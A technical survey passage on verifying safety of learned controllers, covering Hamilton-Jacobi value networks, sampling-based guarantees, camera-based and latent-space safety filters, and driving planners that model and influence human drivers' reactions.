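Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin's *DeepReach* (2020) trains a network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value function directly. In continuous time and without disturbances, the recursion for that function becomes an equation:

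$$\min\Big\{\ell(x) - V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u \in U} \nabla V \cdot f_c(x,u)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the margin to failure and $T$ is the end of the time horizon. Training picks random states and times, computes the left-hand side from the network's output and gradients, and penalises its distance from zero, so nobody has to supply correct values.

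Only the values at time $T$ are known at the start, so training begins there and gradually extends backwards, as *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) explains. Later versions write the value as

$$V(x,t) = \ell(x) + (T-t)\,N(x,t)$$

where $N$ is the network. At $t = T$ the second term vanishes, so the final condition holds automatically.

The networks use sine activation functions instead of ReLU because the equation contains gradients, and a ReLU network's gradient jumps from one constant value to another. According to *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023), a ReLU version failed to learn the correct value function even with three variables.

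*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) extends earlier theory to show that DeepReach converges to the true value everywhere in the region. This result holds only in the limit, which no real training run reaches. When Kim and colleagues compared their DeepReach-based network with a grid solution for a single car described by three variables, the two safe sets overlapped by 97 to 98%, but the network wrongly classified about 2% of the points as safe.

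### Safety values from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also produce a safety value, $Q(x,u)$, which rates an action in a given state. The filter then needs no model while it runs, because it only has to look up the value of the proposed action. The usual training rule is

$$Q(x,u) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u' \in U} Q\big(f(x,u),u'\big)\Big\}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the ordinary safety recursion. A value below 1 makes repeated updates converge but gives later failures less weight.

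The effect can make an unsafe state look safe. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 33 m from an obstacle, would end up 33 cm past the point of contact even under full braking. With one-second steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the rule assigns this state a value of +0.22 m, so a filter would treat it as safe. This error remains even if the network learns the rule perfectly.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, therefore use the discounted value only as a starting point. They then check two conditions for every state and action that the network rates as safe. The state must not be a failure, and after the action there must be a next action that the network also rates as safe. A separate policy network proposes this next action, and if it is rated safe, the second condition holds. Each counterexample goes back into training.

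The method worked on four tasks, including a unicycle and a robot arm, using networks with three to six inputs. In all four, the network classed some hazardous states as safe before it was corrected. The verified safe sets ranged in size from 0.47 to 0.69, apparently as a share of all the states and actions considered. With a standard network, the verified set shrank to zero every time, which is the useless solution again. Li and colleagues' network multiplies one set of features computed from the state by another computed from the state and action. This seems to make it easier to correct one mistake without losing the rest of the set. Their filter runs without a model, but the proof still needs one to determine the next state.

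### Working without a network, or repairing it in flight

*Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) describes a way to learn the set without a neural network. The system no longer has to stay in the set, but it must be able to return within a fixed time $\tau$, and the set must exclude states from which failure within $\tau$ is unavoidable. The algorithm divides the state space into cells and simulates thousands of control sequences from the centre of each cell. Two paths that start within $r$ of each other and use the same controls are at most $re^{Lt}$ apart after time $t$, where $L$ limits how quickly the dynamics can separate them. If a path from the centre always stays farther than this from the failure set, the same controls avoid failure from every state in the cell.

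The theorem seems to have a gap as written. It requires that some control avoid failure for $\tau$ seconds and that some control bring the system back, but these can be different controls. For example, a robot next to a thin wall could satisfy the first condition by standing still and the second by driving through the wall. A sound version has to require that the same control do both.

In the test, an aircraft with three state variables had to evade another. The computed unsafe region contained all of the reference region at every resolution, while a standard grid method captured only 51% of it at the coarsest. At the finest resolution, the new method took 20 seconds and the grid method took 84. However, the reference region was itself the finest grid solution. The number of cells also still grows quickly, since splitting one cell gives 27 pieces with three variables and 19,683 with nine.

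In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues keep the learned function and repair it while the robot is moving. They start the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion from the existing function, as Tonkens and Herbert did offline, and rerun it when the robot detects a new obstacle or wind. A faster version, HJ-Patch, updates only states near the edge of the safe set where the value is still falling. If it converges, it finds the largest safe set inside the original guess.

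They tested the full repair on a real quadcopter, using a model with four state variables. In all ten trials with an obstacle that had been hidden from view, the quadcopter avoided it, and in nine out of ten trials with a fan, it flew through the wind. Without the updates, it crashed in all 20. The sensing was simulated, a motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's position, and a desktop computer did the calculations.

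The guarantee applies only after the recursion has converged, which took up to two seconds in the obstacle test. A car at 20 m/s travels 40 m in that time. If a new obstacle makes the car's current state unsafe, updating the function cannot make that state safe.

### What 3,000 clean samples show

If exact verification is out of reach, engineers can sample. Suppose they draw 3,000 states independently from some distribution and find no violation. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls to 5% when

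$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

They can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate under that distribution is at most about 0.1%. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so 3,000 samples are enough however many there are.

The bound is about an average, so it can't show whether a particular state is safe. At 20 m/s, the network that put the edge of the safe set at 33.2 m is wrong only about a strip of gaps 13 cm wide. If the engineers draw gaps evenly between 0 and 200 m, that strip makes up 0.067% of the distribution, and 3,000 draws will miss it about 13% of the time. In those cases the statistical claim is correct, because 0.067% is below 0.1%. But the last-moment filter brings the car into that strip on every approach, so the car hits the vehicle every time.

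Kim and colleagues used sampling to correct their network as well as to assess it. They simulated 3 million runs of the three cars and compared the closest approach in each run with the network's prediction. They then used conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability, to set a margin $\delta$. They subtracted $\delta$ from the value everywhere, so that states still classed as safe would be safe with that probability. The table gives their results with a barrier-style filter and a middle setting for its decay rate.

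| Network | Wrongly classed as safe | Wrongly classed as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard neural barrier function | 28.2% | 1.6% |
| DeepReach-based, uncorrected | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepReach-based, with margin | 0.0% | 12.0% |

In this test, the margin removed the dangerous errors but also rejected many safe states. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) presents a method that rejects fewer safe states by accounting for outliers, so that a few large errors don't shrink the safe set more than necessary.

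The samples also have to be fresh. Suppose a team retrains its network after every failed test, and each new version still has a violation rate of 0.1%. Each version has a 5% chance of passing a test with 3,000 new samples. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one version has passed is 64%.

### Proof or sampling?

An exact check would have found the 13 cm strip, and its result doesn't depend on how often the system visits those states. This makes it the better choice for a safety filter, because a policy that the filter keeps overriding will repeatedly bring the system back to the edge of the safe set. But an exact check needs equations for the dynamics and a network that the solver can handle. Li and colleagues' network had only 2,560 parameters.

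Sampling works with any simulator and any network, but the number of samples needed rises as the tolerated failure rate falls. Supporting a limit of one violation in a million takes about 3 million samples with no violations, and a limit of one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Engineers can also sample a real machine, which tests things the model leaves out. A few hundred stops on a track would probably miss the 13 cm strip, but they could reveal that the brakes sometimes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6, which a proof about the model cannot.

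## What can be guaranteed when the controller acts on camera images?

Engineers can prove that a camera-based controller is safe for every image that a model of the camera can produce, or for every perception error within an assumed bound. Nobody has a proof that covers every image a real camera might take. For the newest robot policies, the evidence of safety is mostly collision counts.

### Why images defeat the usual proof

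A network verifier needs a formula for the inputs and another for the requirement. For ACAS Xu, the inputs were five numbers with known ranges. A camera-based braking network would need a rule such as "if the image contains a pedestrian, brake", and nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values.

A closed-loop proof also requires a model of which image the camera will take in each state. The same 40 m gap gives different pixels at noon, at dusk and with rain on the lens. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach that models the camera exactly, using an idealised lens and a world made of triangles. Verification took about an hour for synthetic road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges, but a real street has far more detail.

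Splitting the inputs into pieces doesn't help either, because halving the range of every pixel in an image of just 8 by 16 pixels gives $2^{128}$ pieces, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Verifiers can show that a network tolerates a little noise in one photo, but that result doesn't cover changes such as new lighting or skid marks.

Researchers therefore replace the camera, or both the camera and the perception network, with a simpler model. Their usual test case is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses images from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the taxiway centre line and its heading error.

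### A generative network in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a generator, $G$, to draw the runway as the camera would show it. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position $p$, its heading error $\theta$, and two extra numbers $z$ for variation such as the visibility of the centre-line dashes. Joined to the perception network $N$, it gives

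$$(\hat p, \hat\theta) = N\big(G(p,\theta,z)\big), \qquad \phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

where $\phi$ is the steering angle. The image is now an intermediate step inside a larger network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the 20-metre-wide runway from any position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft that starts within 10 degrees of straight reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for some cells at the edge of the runway where the aircraft points outwards.

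To make the proof feasible, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduced the original colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, and replaced the first generator with a smaller network. All the training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator.

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues sensibly measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one, but the generator is unlikely to reproduce any real image exactly. The proof doesn't limit how differently the network might steer on an image just outside the generated set.

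The same approach now works on a harder problem, a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle using images of 32 by 32 pixels. An earlier method left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells in the state space undecided. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settles every cell of the greyscale version, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. No controller could avoid most of these failures, because the car can brake at 7.9 m/s² at most, which makes a crash unavoidable in just under a third of the state space.

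For the colour version, they replaced the adversarial generator with a world model, a network that predicts what a system will observe. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions. After 550 hours on a graphics processor, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498, with the other 1,825 unresolved.

The proof was harder with the more accurate perception network. That network, with an average distance error of 17 cm, yielded 10 proved cells in about ten hours of computation, while a simpler one with an error of 38 cm yielded 120. All the images came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their model to a real camera.

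### A bound on the perception error

A perception contract is a relation $M(s, \hat s)$ between the true state $s$ and the estimate $\hat s$, with no reference to pixels. For example, it can state that the two differ by less than a certain amount. Engineers check on labelled data that the perception system obeys the contract, and they prove that the rest of the system is safe with any estimate the contract allows.

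The proof uses the ordinary methods for systems without cameras. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) makes clear that the check on data remains a test rather than a proof. Mitra and colleagues explain that a network verifier can't replace this test, because the contract refers to the true state behind the image, which isn't an input to the network.

Contracts whose error bounds vary with the state allow more freedom than contracts with fixed bounds. Suppose tests suggest that a car's estimate of the gap is always within 5% of the true value. At 20 m/s the car needs 33.3 m to stop, so it has to brake by the time the estimate reaches 35 m. A fixed bound in metres would have to cover the largest error, which is 5 m at a gap of 100 m, so the car would have to brake by the time the estimate reaches 38.3 m.

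Contracts can also help find the operational design domain. Engineers start with a wide range of conditions and shrink it until both the check and the proof succeed. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applied contracts to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates, and found that a low sun could make the system unsafe.

At runtime the machine has only the estimate, so it has to work back from that to the possible true states. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a model to produce a set around each estimate that contains the true state with high probability. A quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on its pad, while one without them failed.

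Measurement-robust control barrier functions, which Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced and tested on a simulated Segway, build the error into a safety filter. The barrier condition has to hold for every state consistent with the measurement. For the braking car with $h = g - v^2/2b$, an exact speed and a gap error of at most $\varepsilon$, the limit on acceleration becomes

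$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha(\hat h - \varepsilon)}{v} - 1\right)$$

where $\hat h$ is the barrier's value at the estimated gap. At an estimated 40 m and 20 m/s, with $\alpha = 1$ per second, an error of up to 2 m raises the required braking from 4 to 4.6 m/s². If the next image suddenly lowers the estimate, the formula can demand more than the 6 m/s² available. Full braking is still safe in that case, but the filter needs an explicit rule to apply it.

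The bound can also be probabilistic. Mitra and colleagues describe a simulated racing car with noisy laser measurements, for which conformal prediction supported a guarantee of 75% safety, which is too low for a car carrying passengers.

### A probability for each mistake

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced TaxiNet's camera and network with a table of error rates. They used a larger network than Katz and colleagues, with full-size colour images, and counted its mistakes on 11,108 labelled images. These are the results for heading:

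| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers position. The tables and a simple model of the aircraft and its controller together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees, within a given number of steps.

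For example, an aircraft may be on the centre line and heading right. The network estimates its position correctly with probability 0.842 and mistakes its heading for left with probability 0.107. If both happen, the controller steers further right and the aircraft exceeds the 35-degree limit. The model treats the two estimates as independent, so this failure has a probability of about 9% in a single step.

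Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check on the network's internal activity that rejects suspicious images. About 82% of the images passed, and among those the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. If ten images in a row fail, the system aborts. The chance of that in the model is about 3 in 100 million, because each image passes or fails independently of the others. On a real taxiway, glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next nine too.

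The analysis assumes that the error rates never change. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much these rates depend on lighting. In bright scenes with the aircraft centred and straight, TaxiNet was right in 964 images and wrongly reported a turn to one particular side in 44. In dark scenes, the corresponding counts were 499 and 621. A table built from bright images would therefore give a badly wrong probability of failure at night.

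The error rates are also only estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they couldn't compute them for more than four steps within two hours.

### Safety filters in a latent space

Some failures are hard to define even with perfect perception. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A spill would be extremely difficult to define in terms of positions and speeds, but people can easily recognise one in a photo.

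Their filter works in a latent space, a compressed representation of images that a network learns from data. An encoder turns each image into a latent state $z$, and a transition model predicts the next latent state after an action. A classifier, $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled images, is negative for failures. Reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions then approximates the safety value:

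$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $a$ is the action and $z'$ the predicted next state. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion with an average in place of the worst disturbance, so even an exact solution would not give a robust guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues say the assurance would hold only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

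They first tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which the correct answer can be computed on a grid. The image-based filter wrongly classed 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Its fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where a perfect controller would have succeeded, and a version trained on the exact state did so from 246.

On the real arm, the team deliberately trained a policy to lift the bag by its closed end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%. About a quarter of the filtered runs still had a spill, but the bag lost less than 5% of its contents in all except one of them.

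A latent filter can't distinguish situations that the encoder represents identically. Suppose an encoder records the gap and the speed but drops the sheen of a wet road. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a 35 m gap can stop in time if it brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road, but not if it manages only 5 m/s² on a wet one. The filter must make the same decision in both cases, so it is either too cautious in the dry or unsafe in the wet. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that an encoder trained only to predict the next latent state may discard the unstable behaviour that matters. Some designs therefore include safety labels in the encoder's training, or add a second encoder trained only on those labels.

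The world model's predictions can also be wrong. When Nakamura and colleagues omitted right turns from the training data, the filter classed states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. That mistake was cautious, but nothing ensures that others will be. The follow-up by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), accounts for the model's uncertainty to avoid failures in situations unlike the training data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses the same weakness.

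Two other projects from 2026 use barrier functions in a latent space, but neither starts from images. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) encode the 16 state variables of a simulated quadrotor with a hanging load. They pass a whole set of possible states through the encoder and require the barrier condition to hold for the worst one. The quadrotor flew through a gate without a collision in all five attempts, compared with one in five when the filter checked only the best estimate. But the latent model's prediction error was too large for their theorem, so the result isn't a certified guarantee for the physical system.

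Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, encode a robot arm's joint angles and gripper position. Their planner succeeded in 75.6% of attempts with one fixed obstacle but only 33.0% with random obstacles. They blame the training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles and so visited different states from the corrected planner.

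### Filters for vision-language-action models

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, found that including a safety rule in a vision-language-action model's instructions can have little effect on the robot's movements. They instead gave the rule to a separate latent filter, which reduced violations and partially generalized to rules it had not been trained on.

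Most other filters for these models work with geometry. The model outputs a short sequence of movements, and the filter corrects each one before the arm carries it out. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a vision-language model to name the hazard, say a glass, and a detector to find it in the camera images. The system fits an ellipsoid around the glass using depth camera measurements and tracks the glass's movement in the video. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and a barrier-function program keeps them all away from the glass.

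In simulations with several kinds of hazard motion, Agarwal's filter cut the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%. The share of runs that completed the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. A real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 filtered runs and 11 of 16 unfiltered ones. Agarwal presents these as empirical results and doesn't claim a guarantee. One reason is that when the program finds no safe correction, the arm carries out the policy's original movement, even though it may cause a collision.

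A geometric filter also has to identify the object the robot is supposed to touch. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this using the policy's own attention heads, the parts of the network that weigh different regions of the image. A few of these heads consistently focus on the object the arm is about to reach for. The filter treats everything else as an obstacle and updates the positions at every step.

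With moving obstacles, the average collision rate across four groups of tasks was 76% without a filter and 27% with Park and colleagues' filter. A filter that used only the obstacle's starting position lowered the rate to just 71%. With stationary obstacles, it did slightly better than theirs (21% against 27%), partly because the simulator gave it exact starting positions. Park and colleagues protect only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

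Preventing collisions doesn't ensure that the robot finishes its task, as the experiments on intervention-robust training showed.

### Detecting danger and choosing an action

A vision-language-action model can produce several plans for the same situation, so a filter could predict the outcome of each and pick a safe one. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) asks how good the predictions have to be, and starts with perfect ones by using the simulator itself as the world model.

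Each plan covers half a second, and the robot carries out the first half before it asks for a new one. A run counts as unsafe if the robot moves an unrelated object by more than 5 mm, presses with more than 200 newtons, hits itself, or tilts a carried object too far. The filter works as follows:

1. Simulate the policy's first plan from an exact copy of the current state, and use it if it causes no violation.
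2. Otherwise, simulate 15 more plans and choose the one with the fewest violations.
3. If all 16 are unsafe, also try lifting the arm, either straight up or away from the nearest unrelated object.

Bolla tested three policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and one of them on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the conditions. The share of safe runs rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. For the policy π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the set of longer tasks, it rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 88% to 83%.

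Bolla then trained six neural networks, called critics, to predict whether a plan would cause a violation. Such predictors are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that the predictor rates a random unsafe case as more dangerous than a random safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The critics scored up to 0.864, but a critic that saw only the state, not the plan, also scored 0.864, so the score doesn't show that the critics could tell safe plans from unsafe ones.

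At a crowded table, 12 of 16 plans might be unsafe, while at an empty one all 16 are safe. A critic that rates every plan at the crowded table as dangerous and every plan at the empty one as harmless would have an AUROC of 0.9, but it couldn't pick out the four safe plans at the crowded table. When Bolla compared only plans from the same state, the five critics that received the plan scored between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing.

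Models that explicitly predict the future did no better. One video model had a median error of 6.5 mm when predicting where disturbed objects would end up, compared with 5.8 mm from assuming that the objects would not move.

Even the exact simulator needs accurate object positions. Bolla added random errors to the positions of objects that the robot wasn't touching. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of shorter tasks, and 34% on LIBERO-10, where the loss was within the statistical uncertainty. Part of the loss came from the 5 mm rule, because the filter can't detect a new violation if an error makes an object appear to have moved too far already.

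Real position estimates were sometimes much less accurate than their median error. One camera-based estimator had a median error of 0.56 mm for unrelated objects, but one estimate in ten was off by at least 3.4 mm. Its errors were larger for the objects the robot was handling. In a quarter of decisions, these errors made a rule appear already broken, so the filter did not intervene.

The study also supports the older idea of a trusted fallback. In 43% of the LIBERO-Spatial decisions where π0.5's first plan was unsafe, none of 64 sampled plans was safe. A simpler filter that tried only the two lifting movements, without comparing other plans, came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety rate on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. For this policy, most of the gain came from stopping and lifting the arm at the right time.

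The results for critics may partly reflect their training data. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions offered both safe and unsafe plans, and all came from one policy. All experiments were in simulation. The filter is far too slow for a real robot, because the lookahead took 5 to 8 seconds when the first plan was unsafe and the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second.

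## How does a controller model human drivers and plan around their reactions?

A controller can model a driver as someone who tends to choose movements that score well on a reward function, which engineers fit to recorded driving. The controller then predicts the driver's reaction to each of its possible plans and picks the plan with the best outcome. In simulator studies, real drivers moved in the intended direction, but not exactly as the controller predicted.

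### Why treating drivers as moving obstacles makes a car timid

The planners that Sadigh criticised treat other drivers as moving obstacles, whose paths don't depend on what the automated car does.

Suppose traffic is flowing at 20 m/s with 30 m between cars, and an automated car 5 m long has to merge at the same speed. The braking rule from the highway proof requires 16.7 m in front of the car and another 16.7 m behind it, so the gap must be 38.4 m including the car's length. The car can't merge unless the gap grows, but if the driver behind slows by 1 m/s, the gap will be long enough in under nine seconds.

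Oliveira, Nair and Wahlberg (2023), in *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control*, simulated a car waiting at a junction while a faster vehicle approached. When the planner assumed that the other driver would hold their speed, it waited, and in heavy traffic it could have waited indefinitely, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. When it assumed that the driver would slow down to keep a safe distance, it pulled out. Needless stops at intersections might also cause rear-end collisions, according to Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023) in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*.

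Pulling out is only safe if the other driver slows down, so the planner needs a good model of when and how strongly drivers react.

### Inferring what a driver cares about

Sadigh writes the driver's reward at each moment as a weighted sum of features:

$$r_H(x, u_R, u_H) = w \cdot \varphi(x, u_R, u_H)$$

Here $u_R$ is the automated car's action and $u_H$ is the human driver's. The five features in $\varphi$ measure closeness to the edge of the road, position in the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to other cars. The weights $w$ describe how much the driver cares about each feature.

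Nobody drives with perfect consistency, so the model makes good movements likely rather than certain:

$$P(u_H \mid x_0, u_R, w) = \frac{\exp R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)}{\int \exp R_H(x_0, u_R, \tilde u_H)\, d\tilde u_H}$$

$R_H$ is the total reward over the next few seconds, and the integral covers everything the driver could have done. Researchers call a person who behaves like this noisily rational.

Inverse reinforcement learning runs the model backwards. It starts from recorded driving and searches for the weights that make the recorded movements most probable. The integral is usually too hard to compute, so Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a sum over a limited set of candidate trajectories, such as changing lane or staying put at various speeds. The gradient of the log-likelihood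 is then easy to interpret:

$$\nabla_w J = \sum_{\text{recordings}} \Big[ f_{\text{driven}} - \sum_i P(i \mid w)\, f_i \Big]$$

Each $f$ is the sum of a trajectory's features over time. The gradient is $f$ for the trajectory the driver took, minus the average $f$ that the model predicts.

For example, suppose the only feature is time saved, which is 1 if the driver overtakes a lorry and 0 if the driver stays behind it. A driver overtakes in three out of four similar situations. With $w = 0$, the model predicts overtaking half the time, so the gradient is $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$ per situation and the algorithm raises $w$. It stops at $w = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$, where the predicted rate of overtaking matches the driver's 75%.

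Huang and colleagues applied the method to NGSIM, a dataset of recorded highway traffic. A separate reward function for each driver matched that driver's movements better than a single function shared by all drivers. The fit also depended on predicting how other cars would respond, including any braking that a manoeuvre would force on them.

Sadigh had much less data, and learned the weights from a single person driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. The planner used those weights to predict how other people would react to a car programmed to influence them.

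### From a game to a nested optimisation

A two-player game is the natural way to describe two drivers who affect each other. Each driver's reward depends on both drivers' actions, and neither knows the other's reward. A standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither driver would gain by changing only their own.

Sadigh rejects solving for a game's equilibrium in driving because it takes far too much computation and it isn't clear which equilibrium to choose when there are several. People also don't solve for equilibria in everyday tasks.

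The simplified version lets the car commit to a plan and has the driver respond to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The driver makes the best of the car's plan but doesn't try to change it. This assumes that the driver can tell what the car will do over the planning horizon, which is plausible only if the horizon is short. The result is one optimisation inside another:

$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

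$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big)$$

The first line gives the driver's best response to the car's plan. The second finds the plan that maximizes the car's reward, $R_R$, given that response. The car carries out only the first step of the plan and then repeats the calculation from the new state.

### The response gradient

To improve a plan, the optimiser needs to know how the car's reward changes as the plan changes. By the chain rule, there is a direct effect and an effect through the driver:

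$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The last factor, the response gradient, is the difficult one because $u_H^*$ is the result of an optimisation and has no formula. Implicit differentiation gets around this. At the driver's best response, the slope of the driver's reward is zero:

$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial u_H}\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big) = 0$$

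This holds for every plan $u_R$, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $u_R$ changes, and its derivative with respect to $u_R$ is zero too:

$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R} = 0$$

Solving for the response gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

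A small example confirms the formula. Let $u_R$ and $u_H$ be the two cars' speeds, with the automated car in front, and let the driver's reward be

$$R_H = -(u_H - c)^2 - k(u_H - u_R)^2$$

The driver prefers to travel at speed $c$ but also wants to match the speed of the automated car ahead, and $k$ is the weight on matching. The second derivative with respect to $u_H$ is $-2(1+k)$ and the mixed derivative is $2k$, so the formula gives a response gradient of $k/(1+k)$. Solving directly for the best response gives $u_H^* = (c + k u_R)/(1+k)$, which has the same slope. With $k = 1$, the gradient is 0.5, so the driver slows by 0.5 m/s for every 1 m/s that the automated car slows.

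Now suppose both cars prefer 20 m/s, but the automated car would also like the driver behind to slow to 17 m/s, say to open a gap for a third vehicle:

$$R_R = -(u_R - 20)^2 - (u_H - 17)^2$$

At 20 m/s the direct effect is zero, so a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle would keep that speed. The effect through the driver is $-6 \times 0.5 = -3$, so slowing down would help. The best speed is 18.8 m/s, and the model predicts that the driver will slow to 19.4 m/s.

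The formula works only if the reward function is smooth and the driver's best response isn't at a physical limit, such as full braking. It also fails at the point where a driver would switch from braking to changing lanes, because the best response jumps there.

### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people with at least two years' driving experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals and saw the road from above. In the control condition, the automated car's reward covered ordinary goals such as avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. In the experimental condition, the reward had an extra term for a particular reaction from the driver.

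| Intended reaction | What the car did | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Merged in front of the driver | F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| Move left or right | Blocked two lanes, leaving the third free | F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| Cross an intersection first | Backed up slightly | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

All three p-values are below 0.0001, so differences this large would be very unlikely if the extra term had no effect. The optimiser found these manoeuvres, which nobody had programmed, because the model predicted they would work.

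The drivers didn't match the model exactly. In the first scenario they slowed down, but their speeds differed from those of a simulated driver perfectly following the learned reward function. The tests show that the car could reliably influence drivers' behaviour in a chosen direction. A safety argument would need a limit on how far a driver might be from the predicted position, which is a much stronger claim. The study also covered only one human driver at a time.

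Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, object that most planners of this kind are tested without real drivers, usually against simulated ones that often rely on simple models known to misrepresent people. They tested Sadigh's controller in a simulated highway merge with human participants, using merges between two human drivers as the baseline. Besides merging success, they measured how safe people felt, how they rated the other car's driving and how hard they had to work. They conclude that these measures reveal important differences in drivers' experience that the usual speed and collision figures leave out.

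### Is the car exploiting other drivers?

A car can save time by cutting in front of another driver and making them brake. In the equations above, that driver's inconvenience doesn't lower the car's reward unless an engineer adds a term for it to $R_R$. Without that term, the optimiser will favour cutting in front of considerate drivers, because they make room.

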